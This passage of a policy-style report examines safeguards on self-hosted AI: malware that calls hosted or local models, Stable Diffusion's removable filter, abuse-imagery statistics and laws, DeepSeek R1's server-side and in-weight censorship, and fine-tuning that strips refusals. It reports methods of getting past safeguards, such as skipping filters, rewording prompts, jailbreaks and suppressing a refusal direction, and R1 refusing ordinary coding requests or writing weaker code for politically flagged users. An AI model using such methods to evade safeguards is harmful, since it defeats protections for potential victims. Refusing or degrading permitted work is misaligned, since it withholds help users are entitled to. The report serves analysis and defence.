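Defenders could also watch what the program does. This may be harder than with older ransomware, which is typically detectable because it reads and rewrites large amounts of data. Raz and colleagues monitored one attack on the company server and saw no surge in reading or writing, mainly because the program encrypted only nine files. Its network traffic stayed below 30 kilobytes per second. But this was a single run, and the monitoring missed much of the writing that encryption requires, so a better detector might have noticed more.

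The team recommends monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoy files that no legitimate user would open. It also suggests that organisations allow outgoing connections only to AI services they have approved. This last measure is particularly well suited to countering the self-hosted design, since an attacker's private server would not be on the approved list. None of these defences requires identifying the attacker or getting help from the model's developer.

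Some proposed defences depend on a hosted model. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hidden markers as a safeguard, on the grounds that AI-powered malware has to send stolen documents to an outside model for analysis. A hosting company could act on such a marker, but an attacker running their own model has no reason to look for it.

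### Malware that calls hosted models

The first malware that Google saw using a language model in a live operation relied on a model hosted on someone else's server. In June 2025, Google's analysts identified a program that the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using against Ukraine, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* describes how it arrived as an email attachment disguised as an AI image generator. While the victim made pictures, the program requested commands from the model to collect documents and information about the computer.

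That model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is open-weight, but APT28 did not host it. The malware reached it through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen access keys. Hugging Face could therefore see the requests and block the keys, even though anyone could have downloaded the same model.

Billy Leonard of Google's threat intelligence team told Axios that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but he worried that hackers who download open models may be able to "turn down the guardrails" (*AI-powered malware is here*, 2025).

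PROMPTFLUX, which Google also found in June 2025, shows what a provider can do when it hosts the model. The program used Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version was designed to rewrite itself every hour. It was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's device. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, then used what it learned to improve its filters and Gemini itself.

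Calling a hosted model also leaves evidence in the malware. A program needs a key to identify its account, and each service's keys follow a recognisable format. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search for such keys in a year of VirusTotal files. The search found over 7,000 samples containing more than 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake. The researchers also searched for prompts, which led them to MalTerminal, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in an attack.

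Attackers have started to prepare for losing access to the models their malware uses. PROMPTSPY, a program that takes control of Android phones, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the screen. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that its operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling it. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that CLOSEDQUORUM, discovered in September 2026, consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before deciding what to do, and can continue if one of them becomes unavailable. Blocking a single account is less effective against such programs, and no one company can see or stop everything they do.

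### Which design attackers use

| Malware | Model it calls | Who runs the model | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock | gpt-oss | The attacker (in the experiment, the researchers) | The company renting out the server, if there is one |
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Qwen2.5-Coder | Reached through Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google | Google |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Google | Google |
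| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Google | Google, until the attacker supplies a new key |
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Several services | Each service, for its own model only |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's machine | Depends on the tool | The victim, or the provider if the tool uses a hosted model |

Six of these eight programs call hosted models. QUIETVAULT, which steals passwords and access keys, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. Only PromptLock was built for a self-hosted model, and it was a research project. By November 2025, Google had seen only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT in real operations. Google judged that HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code that downloads more malware, was probably a proof of concept.

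The criminal market also seems to prefer hosted models. One toolkit, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that Google found it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google disabled the accounts it found. It concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones, which has created a trade in stolen keys.

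These eight cases are not a representative sample, and the way researchers find such malware probably exaggerates the share that uses hosted models. A search for API keys finds only programs that contain one. AI companies can also count offenders among their own customers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Nobody can produce an equivalent figure for self-hosted models.

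Attackers appear to be starting to combine hosted and local models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, November 2026) describes an attacker's server that Google found exposed on the internet. The server held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to both leading hosted models and local ones. The system compared web applications before and after security updates, looked for the flaw that the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. If the hosted providers had closed its accounts, the local models would still have been available, though perhaps less capable.

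exploit_agent also keeps the model's instructions and answers on the attacker's side. PromptLock has to contact its model from the victim's machine, but exploit_agent sends its targets only the attack itself, so blocking unapproved AI services on the victim's network would not help against it. Defenders may still notice the attacks. Google found that current systems of this kind favour speed over stealth and leave recognisable traces, though it expects the systems to become harder to spot.

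An article in Lawfare argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the strongest hosted models. It describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and suggests that a locally hosted model such as Qwen 3.6 could now automate as much of the work. If so, attackers may still use hosted models mainly for convenience, and could switch if providers became much stricter. Many attackers have little need for either kind of model. Incident responders told Axios in 2025 that most attackers still relied on familiar methods such as phishing emails and stolen passwords.

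### What happens when police seize malware servers

Attackers ran their own servers long before they could run language models on them. Most malware connects to a *command-and-control server*, which sends it commands and collects stolen data. Police can seize such a server if it is in a country that cooperates with them. Many criminals therefore rent from *bulletproof hosts*, companies that ignore complaints about their customers and often operate in countries that don't cooperate with foreign police.

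Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords and other data, shows how much a takedown can achieve. Its developer rented it out to other criminals. In May 2025, Microsoft, the US Justice Department, Europol and Japanese authorities acted together against it. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the previous two months. With a court order, Microsoft seized or blocked about 2,300 domains the malware used and redirected many of them to its own servers. On 19 May, the Justice Department seized two websites where Lumma's customers logged in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those on 21 May.

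Lumma's main server was in a country where the authorities could not seize it. The security company Check Point reported messages from the developer saying that police instead broke in remotely and erased the server and its backups. The service still recovered quickly, and Trend Micro found that it was targeting roughly its usual number of accounts again in June and July. The operators had begun to rely less on Cloudflare and more on Russian hosting companies. A longer decline followed in September, after someone published personal details of people said to be running Lumma, but many of its customers moved to rival products.

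Bulletproof hosts can recover in a similar way. In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host that had served Lumma's operators. In November, it also sanctioned a British company that it described as a front for Aeza, which had been trying to hide its links to its new infrastructure. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes the same pattern with AI accounts in 2026. Google disables the attackers' accounts when it finds them, and the attackers adapt and carry on.

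An attacker who lost a server running an open-weight model would probably recover faster than Lumma's operators, who had to restore a business with customers, login pages and stolen data. The attacker would only need to download the model again and find another machine with enough memory. Seizing the server would still interrupt any attack in progress, because programs like PromptLock cannot continue without a model. But lasting protection has to come mainly from the victim's defences and from services that attackers share with everyone else, such as domain registrars, network operators and companies that rent out graphics cards.

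### Models small enough for the victim's machine

With smaller models, attackers might not need a server of their own. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) points out that Google's Chrome browser now downloads Gemini Nano, a 2 to 4 gigabyte model, to desktop computers and lets web pages use it. Microsoft is adding similar features to its Edge browser. Malware that used such a model would not need a key that a provider could revoke, and its requests to the model would not cross the network.

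These models are not yet very good at controlling attacks. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small model on ordinary hardware controlled an attack program without a cloud service or a human operator, but completed only 10.9% of the tasks it attempted. It could handle a task when the answer followed in one step from what it had observed, but failed when it had to recover from a mistake. The test used a single target, so the success rate on others could be quite different.

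The researchers warn that even a one-in-ten success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker who can repeat the attempt on thousands of machines at almost no cost. The software around the model already worked. The weak part was the model's reasoning, which they expect to improve fastest. An organisation that relied on blocking outside AI services would not notice such an attack, so it would have to detect what the program did to its files and accounts.

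## Stable Diffusion: a removable filter and a filtered training set

The malware cases mostly involved models that somebody else hosted. Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released in August 2022, turns a written description into an image, and anyone could download its weights and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. Rando, Paleka and Lindner (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, considered it comparable to closed image generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen. Stable Diffusion therefore became the first large natural test of what happens when a generative model leaves its developer's servers.

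Stability AI first used a filter that checked images after the model generated them. For version 2, it also removed sexual images from the training data. Neither measure worked for long, and lawmakers have since focused on the people who make and run such models.

### The safety checker

Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise. It removes a little of the noise at each step, guided by the user's description, until a picture is left. The safety checker, a separate program that came with the model, examined only the finished picture.

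The checker relied on CLIP, a model that converts an image or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images and phrases with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The checker calculated the embedding of the finished image and compared it with 17 stored embeddings, each of which stood for an unwanted concept. The measure was cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

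Here a is the image's embedding, b is the concept's, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity to any concept was above a set threshold, the checker replaced the image with a black one.

Like other external filters, the checker was optional for the operator. The image was already in the computer's memory when the checker ran, so an operator could skip the check and still have the finished image. A website that offered Stable Diffusion to visitors could keep the checker on, and the visitors could not turn it off.

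Some people had harmless reasons for doing without the filter, since any threshold will black out some innocent pictures. Rando and colleagues complained that the filter was obfuscated and poorly documented, so businesses that wanted to keep it could not easily tell what it missed. They worked out that it checked for sexual content but not for violence or gore. They advised developers to publish and document safety measures fully so that outsiders can help improve them.

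### Version 2 and its training data

A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual activity looks like can combine the two. A model trained without sexual images should lack the second ability, and an operator cannot restore it by removing a filter. This was the appeal of Stability AI's approach in version 2.0, released in November 2022.

The company used an automatic classifier to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each training image was to be unsafe. For version 2.0, it kept only images that scored below 0.1, a threshold so strict that it also excluded a great many ordinary photographs of people.

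Users soon complained that version 2.0 drew human bodies badly, no longer produced nudes, and was worse at imitating artists and celebrities. The filter caused only some of these changes. Stability AI had also replaced the part of the system that interprets the user's description, and the new part was trained on different data.

Two weeks later, the company released version 2.1 and acknowledged that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. It raised the cut-off to 0.98, which excluded only images that the classifier rated almost certain to be unsafe. It made the new version by training the filtered model further on this less strictly filtered data.

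Anyone with the weights could likewise fine-tune the model on images they chose, and hobbyists published versions that could produce nudity again. In December 2022, the fundraising site Kickstarter shut down a campaign by a group that wanted to pay for retraining on pornographic images, but small-scale fine-tuning didn't require raising money. Many users never moved to version 2 and kept their copies of version 1.5, which Stability AI could not recall.

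Few people had reason to work hard at undoing the new model's data filtering because the older model remained available, so the episode provides little evidence of how much effort the filtering could have withstood. It does suggest that filtering is a weak defence when a model can easily learn the missing ability from a modest number of examples. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering is more durable when developers remove text about a whole field of science.

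### Abuse imagery and imitations of real people

The most serious consequence has been AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making it. The best running count comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that may legally view such material and works to get it removed.

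IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512 and reports that girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The IWF also found images of children under two.

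Videos have increased much faster. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the law's most extreme category, compared with 43% of illegal videos made without AI.

The combined total of still images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This implies about 7,000 stills in 2024, so the number of stills fell by roughly a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. Part of the 40% rise in 2026 therefore reflects the low count in 2025. Even so, analysts found nearly as many images in six months of 2026 as in all of 2024.

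These numbers cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they leave out anything that someone made at home and never shared. They also don't separate images made with self-hosted models from those made with online services. That division may be changing, as the IWF reports that single applications now do what used to take several tools and some technical skill. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF handles.

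The trade in models is more direct evidence of self-hosting. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 models, some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Many such models are small add-on files that change what a general image model produces. They work offline, and anyone who has downloaded one can pass it on privately. The harm to a victim can then continue long after police have found the original photographs.

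Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) analysed model descriptions on two popular hubs and identified almost 35,000 models made to imitate real people. Of these, 96% targeted women. Many of the descriptions signalled an intent to make intimate images without the person's consent. The hubs hosted these models even though their terms of service prohibited them. The count covers models, so the number of images made with them, or of people harmed, could be far higher or lower. But it is useful because uploading a model leaves a public trace, even if the images made with it stay private.

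### Laws on images and on the tools that make them

A law can apply directly to the operator of a model, whatever software is on the server and whether or not the developer knows that the copy exists. But lawmakers have differed on whom to regulate.

| Law | Whom it binds | Someone running a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| UK law on abuse images | Anyone who makes or possesses them | Covered |
| UK offence for tools built to make abuse images | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies such a tool | Covered once in force, even if they have made no image |
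| UK offences for nudification tools | People who make or supply them | Covered if they make or supply one |
| US federal law | People who produce, distribute or possess illegal images | Covered for production. One appeals court protects some private possession |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Companies that provide such systems, and those who use them to make the banned material | Probably not covered if the use is purely personal |

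British law goes furthest in restricting what people can do with models on their own computers. AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery is illegal there, regardless of how realistic it is or which tool produced it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, which should cover a file of model weights. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, models optimised for this purpose were not previously illegal.

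An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion should fall outside the offence, because nobody made or adapted it to create abuse images. People have a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what a file was, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A company that stores a user's file commits no offence if it was unaware of the contents and removes the file promptly once it knows, which gives model hubs a reason to act on reports.

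The Act received Royal Assent in spring 2026, but at the end of July the official text still marked this section as not in force. Separate offences cover tools for making fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published in October 2026, gives police guidance on these offences.

The IWF noted in March 2026 that no US federal law explicitly bans models built for abuse imagery. Prosecutors have to rely on laws about the images, and the main test of those laws involves Stable Diffusion. *United States v. Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) sets out the charges against a defendant in Wisconsin. Prosecutors allege that he used the program to produce realistic abuse images, possessed and distributed them, and sent some to a child under 16.

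The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others, relying on earlier Supreme Court decisions. In 1969, the Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. It later allowed states to punish private possession of abuse images of real children, but in 2002 it rejected the government's arguments for banning virtual ones. In August 2026, the appeals court agreed with the trial judge. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes the holding as deliberately narrow. It protects AI-generated images only if they show no real person and never leave the home.

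This may protect a self-hosting operator less than it seems to, because someone who generates an image has also produced it, and the production charge still stands. The appeals court judges invited the Supreme Court to reconsider its precedents, which long predate such software. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

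### The EU ban on nudification systems

The European Union's new rule mainly targets the companies that supply the software. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate abuse images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

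According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use the system to make the banned material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms.

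For hosted services, this is a strong incentive. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards, and a company can run both on its own servers. It is less clear what the developer of a downloadable model must do. A checker that an operator can leave out is hardly a reliable safeguard. But a developer could argue that a user who has to fine-tune the model first has made a significant technical modification. Regulators and courts will have to decide where to draw the line.

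The ban may not apply to people who run models privately. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts individuals from the duties of users when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If that exemption also applies here, only national criminal law covers someone who makes fake nudes at home. A proposed EU directive would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed for child abuse imagery, but negotiations were still under way in March 2026.

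### Enforcement against private operators

There is little evidence that these laws reach people who run models privately. *Anderegg* is the clearest case, but the allegations go well beyond private use and include distributing images and sending them to a child. Platforms, recipients and investigators may see images that are shared, but they would not see a file that stayed on one computer. The British offence for abuse-image tools was too new by the summer to have produced convictions, and the EU ban has applied for only a few days.

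Investigators who obtain a computer may find useful traces on it. The IWF says that model files and the images they produce sometimes contain records of the training material or the software used, though offenders can often remove these records. The British Act also updates the legal basis for border officers to search devices entering or leaving the country for abuse material. Like a home search, a border check can find a model that never connects to the internet, but only if officers examine the right device.

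## DeepSeek R1: restrictions in the app and restrictions in the model

The Chinese company DeepSeek restricts its language models by running filters on its own servers and by training the models to avoid certain subjects. In January 2025, it released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, both as a hosted chatbot and as a download, so researchers could check which restrictions disappeared when someone else ran the model.

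The restricted subjects are political, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the status of Taiwan and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that could endanger national security or undermine national unity.

These restrictions are useful evidence of where a control operates, because a developer can use the same kinds of filter and training to block questions about Tiananmen or about bombs. DeepSeek also had a strong legal reason to make its restrictions work. Political questions like those about Tiananmen are harmless to ask outside China, so researchers can test thousands of them and publish the answers. Most non-Chinese models answer these questions, which makes it easier to distinguish DeepSeek's own restrictions from the caution that all developers train into their models. *Six misconceptions about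 large language models* (2026) points out that with closed models, outsiders cannot tell which behavior is in the weights and which comes from a filter.

### Answers that disappeared from the screen

Users of DeepSeek's hosted chatbot saw it delete its own answers. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes a test with hundreds of questions about labour rights, asked in Traditional Chinese. DeepSeek would begin an answer, then delete it mid-sentence and display a refusal instead. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* also reports that the chatbot deleted answers.

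When a half-written answer disappears, this suggests that an external filter read the text as it arrived and replaced it, because a language model cannot take back text that has already reached the user's screen. A model that has learned to refuse writes the refusal as its answer.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* by examining the traffic between the chatbots' servers and a browser. In March 2025, they asked DeepSeek's website 80 politically sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated each one five times. The website blocked 28 questions (35%) in English and 30 (38%) in each form of Chinese at least once. The website was running V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, with web search switched on, so the rates may differ for R1.

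The server sent the browser a "stop" signal when an answer finished normally and a "content_filter" signal when it cut an answer off. The browser had usually received almost the entire answer by the time the server cut it off, even though the user could no longer see it.

The website could block a question as soon as it arrived, after the web search, or while the model was writing. It blocked the same questions on arrival every time, but blocked answers less consistently, probably because the model worded them differently on each attempt. "Who is the leader of China?" usually led to a blocked answer, since a correct reply contains Xi Jinping's name. The team eventually got past the filters for every blocked question by rewording it, which shows that the model itself could still answer.

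The test also recorded 36 refusals that came from the model itself, not the filter. The model wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", followed by a sentence about being a helpful and harmless assistant. R1 gives the same reply when it runs outside DeepSeek's servers.

### What remained in the downloaded weights

At first, some people thought that running R1 locally removed the censorship. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) said in February that it appeared to be absent from local copies. Part of the confusion probably arose because people often use the name R1 for six smaller "distilled" models too, which DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The full R1 is far too large for a laptop, but Fortune (2025) ran a distilled model with eight billion weights on one, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen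 massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the full model. The team gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o about subjects sensitive in China. They discarded any that three non-Chinese models treated as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts, so R1's censorship rate on them is 100% by design. When the team translated the prompts, R1 still censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

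A second test avoided this selection by using 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest censorship rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the Mao-era campaign that led to a famine.

R1 refused outright in fewer than 3% of the censored answers to the English prompts. In the rest, it gave an official-sounding statement. Asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these cases it skipped that step. A study that counts only refusals can miss most of the censorship. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found that DeepSeek refused about 36% of prompts in Chinese on 145 sensitive items, compared with at most 2.8% for the non-Chinese models.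 The share of answers that avoided the question may have been higher.

Naseh and colleagues also gave the 10,030 English prompts to other Chinese models.

| Model | How the researchers ran it | Share of prompts censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Outside DeepSeek's app | 100%, because they chose the prompts this way |
| V3 | On Microsoft's cloud service | 13.4% |
| Six distilled R1 models | On their own hardware | 0.15% to 0.30% |
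| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | As a local model | 0.13% |

The contrast between a model and its host is clearest for QwQ, which censored only 13 prompts when run locally but was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Naseh and colleagues do not give a rate for the website, and they could not see how its extra layer worked. The figures for V3, 13% on Microsoft's servers and 35% to 38% on DeepSeek's website, are not directly comparable because the two studies used different questions.

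The distilled models may be more restricted than the table suggests. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search, instead of a fixed list of questions, to find subjects that a model refuses to discuss. It found that the distilled model with 70 billion weights refused a range of subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, including human rights and Taiwan.

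CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides independent evidence that some refusals are in the weights. The security company ran the full R1 without DeepSeek's app or API and asked it to write code for various organisations. R1 refused 45% of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the model.

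Politically sensitive words also affected code that R1 did write. The share of this code with severe security flaws rose from 19% to 27% when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspects this was an unintended effect of political training, but it could not establish the cause. Another language model judged the code, and a human check of a sample found its judgments 91% accurate.

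Putting such a restriction into a model takes little training. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on maths and science tests barely fell, but it also began to censor other political subjects. R1's own restriction was narrower in one respect, because R1 did not censor articles on sensitive subjects when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate them.

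DeepSeek tightened the restrictions in later releases. China Media Project (2025) reports a test by the non-profit SpeechMap, which asked the models 50 questions that are sensitive in China, in Chinese, English and Finnish. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions, the original R1 to 30%, and R1-0528, released in May 2025, to 2%. In English, R1-0528 remained fairly open. DeepSeek made the new version the default on its own services, but copies of earlier versions that people had already downloaded did not change.

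### R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version

An operator outside China cannot remove a restriction in the weights just by avoiding DeepSeek's servers. The American AI search company Perplexity removed such restrictions by fine-tuning the full R1 and released the result, R1 1776, for anyone to download.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity built the training data. Human experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise text about these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, excluding any that contained personal information. For each prompt, the company produced a factual answer with written reasoning in R1's usual style. It then fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers. According to The Decoder, Perplexity did not disclose where the answers came from.

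Perplexity tested R1 1776 on 1,000 prompts and had people and language models judge the answers. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions, while R1 1776 censored none. General ability hardly changed. Scores on three of the four public tests moved by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, fell from about 81% to 79.8%.

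Later tests by others mostly confirm that the refusals had gone. R1 1776 answered all 10,030 of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. Microsoft compared it with MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's own retrained version of R1, on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Microsoft reports 99.3% for both models, evidently the share of previously blocked questions that they answered. However, R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematical reasoning in Chinese, which Perplexity's published tests had not shown.

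Tests by Naseh and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's retraining made the model more likely to answer without making it more reliable. They compared R1 1776's answers to 600 prompts with answers from the original R1, which they got to respond by changing the prompts. One OpenAI model judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. The judges were also language models and can make mistakes.

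Rager and colleagues then found that the refusals could return after *quantization*, a common way to save memory by rounding a model's weights. They tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights, both at normal precision and with each weight rounded to 8 bits. The 8-bit version refused questions on ten groups of sensitive topics, and the normal version answered questions on all ten. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit version gave the same stock apology as DeepSeek's original model.

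Perplexity had tested the normal version during development but was offering the quantized one to customers through its API. It fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. People often quantize large models to fit them on cheaper hardware, so a developer's test of the original weights may not apply to the version that a self-hosting operator runs.

Retraining a model of this size is expensive, and Naseh and colleagues considered it beyond the means of academic researchers. But once Perplexity had paid to retrain R1, others could download the result, *R1 1776*, without paying for the retraining themselves. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model has recorded about 57,000 downloads in a month.

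### Newer Chinese models

Tests in 2026 found both kinds of restriction in newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models help with political influence campaigns. It includes claims critical of China that appear in mainstream reporting and human-rights documents, to separate safety from censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving benign claims, but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for benign claims.

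Kimi K3 was the only model whose provider also blocked some of these requests before the model could respond. Moonshot's API returned a content-filter error for 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. Someone running the weights on another server would avoid those errors but still encounter any refusals Moonshot had trained into the model.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found a similar difference in tests using questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6 produced 20 refusals through Moonshot's own API and none through another company's service. Six of the refusals concerned Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Across eight models from Chinese developers, only 18 of 23,736 attempts in the main results ended in a refusal.

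Refusals are common on political subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that, in English, DeepSeek refused 90% of requests about China and 11% of those about other countries. Kimi K2.6 refused 85% and 11%, respectively. A refusal rate alone is not enough to determine whether the model or its host was responsible.

The language of the question still matters too. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model NIST had tested.

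### Withheld answers and missing skills

R1's weights already contained information that the model withheld, including the facts about Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues found a change to the prompt that produced full answers to about 98% of the questions R1 had censored, without any retraining. Perplexity's fine-tuning therefore mainly had to change how the model used that information.

Removing refusals from a model that never learned a dangerous skill would not supply the missing knowledge. Even a model that has the knowledge may not be able to carry out a long technical task without serious mistakes. R1 1776 is good evidence that a capable company can remove a learned refusal while keeping most of a model's general ability, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to add a skill that the developer had left out.

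A model can strictly censor political topics and still be less strict about harmful requests. NIST found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. An operator can also loosen one kind of restriction while tightening the other. Microsoft trained its version of R1 to answer political questions and refuse harmful requests, and reported that this version produced less harmful content than the original or R1 1776.

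## Refusal training and tamper-resistant training in open language models

Perplexity removed a political restriction from R1 by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning also works on the refusals that developers train into models to prevent harm. Those refusals are often the only safeguard left once someone has downloaded a model, so researchers have tried to make safeguards in the weights harder to remove. The most closely examined attempt is a training method called TAR. Its designers first reported that it withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and later lowered the figure to hundreds. Other researchers have found that it can fail even when they repeat the designers' own attacks.

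### What refusal training changes

A language model that has just finished its main training continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a request for help with a crime, the model may well continue it by giving that help. Developers change this with a second, much shorter stage of training on examples of how an assistant should behave.

The simplest form of refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, which makes refusals more probable. Developers usually add preference training, in which people or another model compare two answers to the same request. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to make a refusal more probable relative to a harmful answer. After enough pairs, the model also refuses requests similar to those in its training.

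Refusal training changes when a model answers, but it does not delete what the model learned earlier. A model acquires most of its knowledge from trillions of tokens in its main training, and Casper and colleagues note that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Someone who wants the withheld material therefore only has to change the model's tendency to decline, as with R1's answers about Tiananmen.

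*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work by Xiangyu Qi and others as evidence that refusals break down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a pattern in those numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Suppressing the refusal direction stops most refusals and leaves the model's other abilities largely intact.

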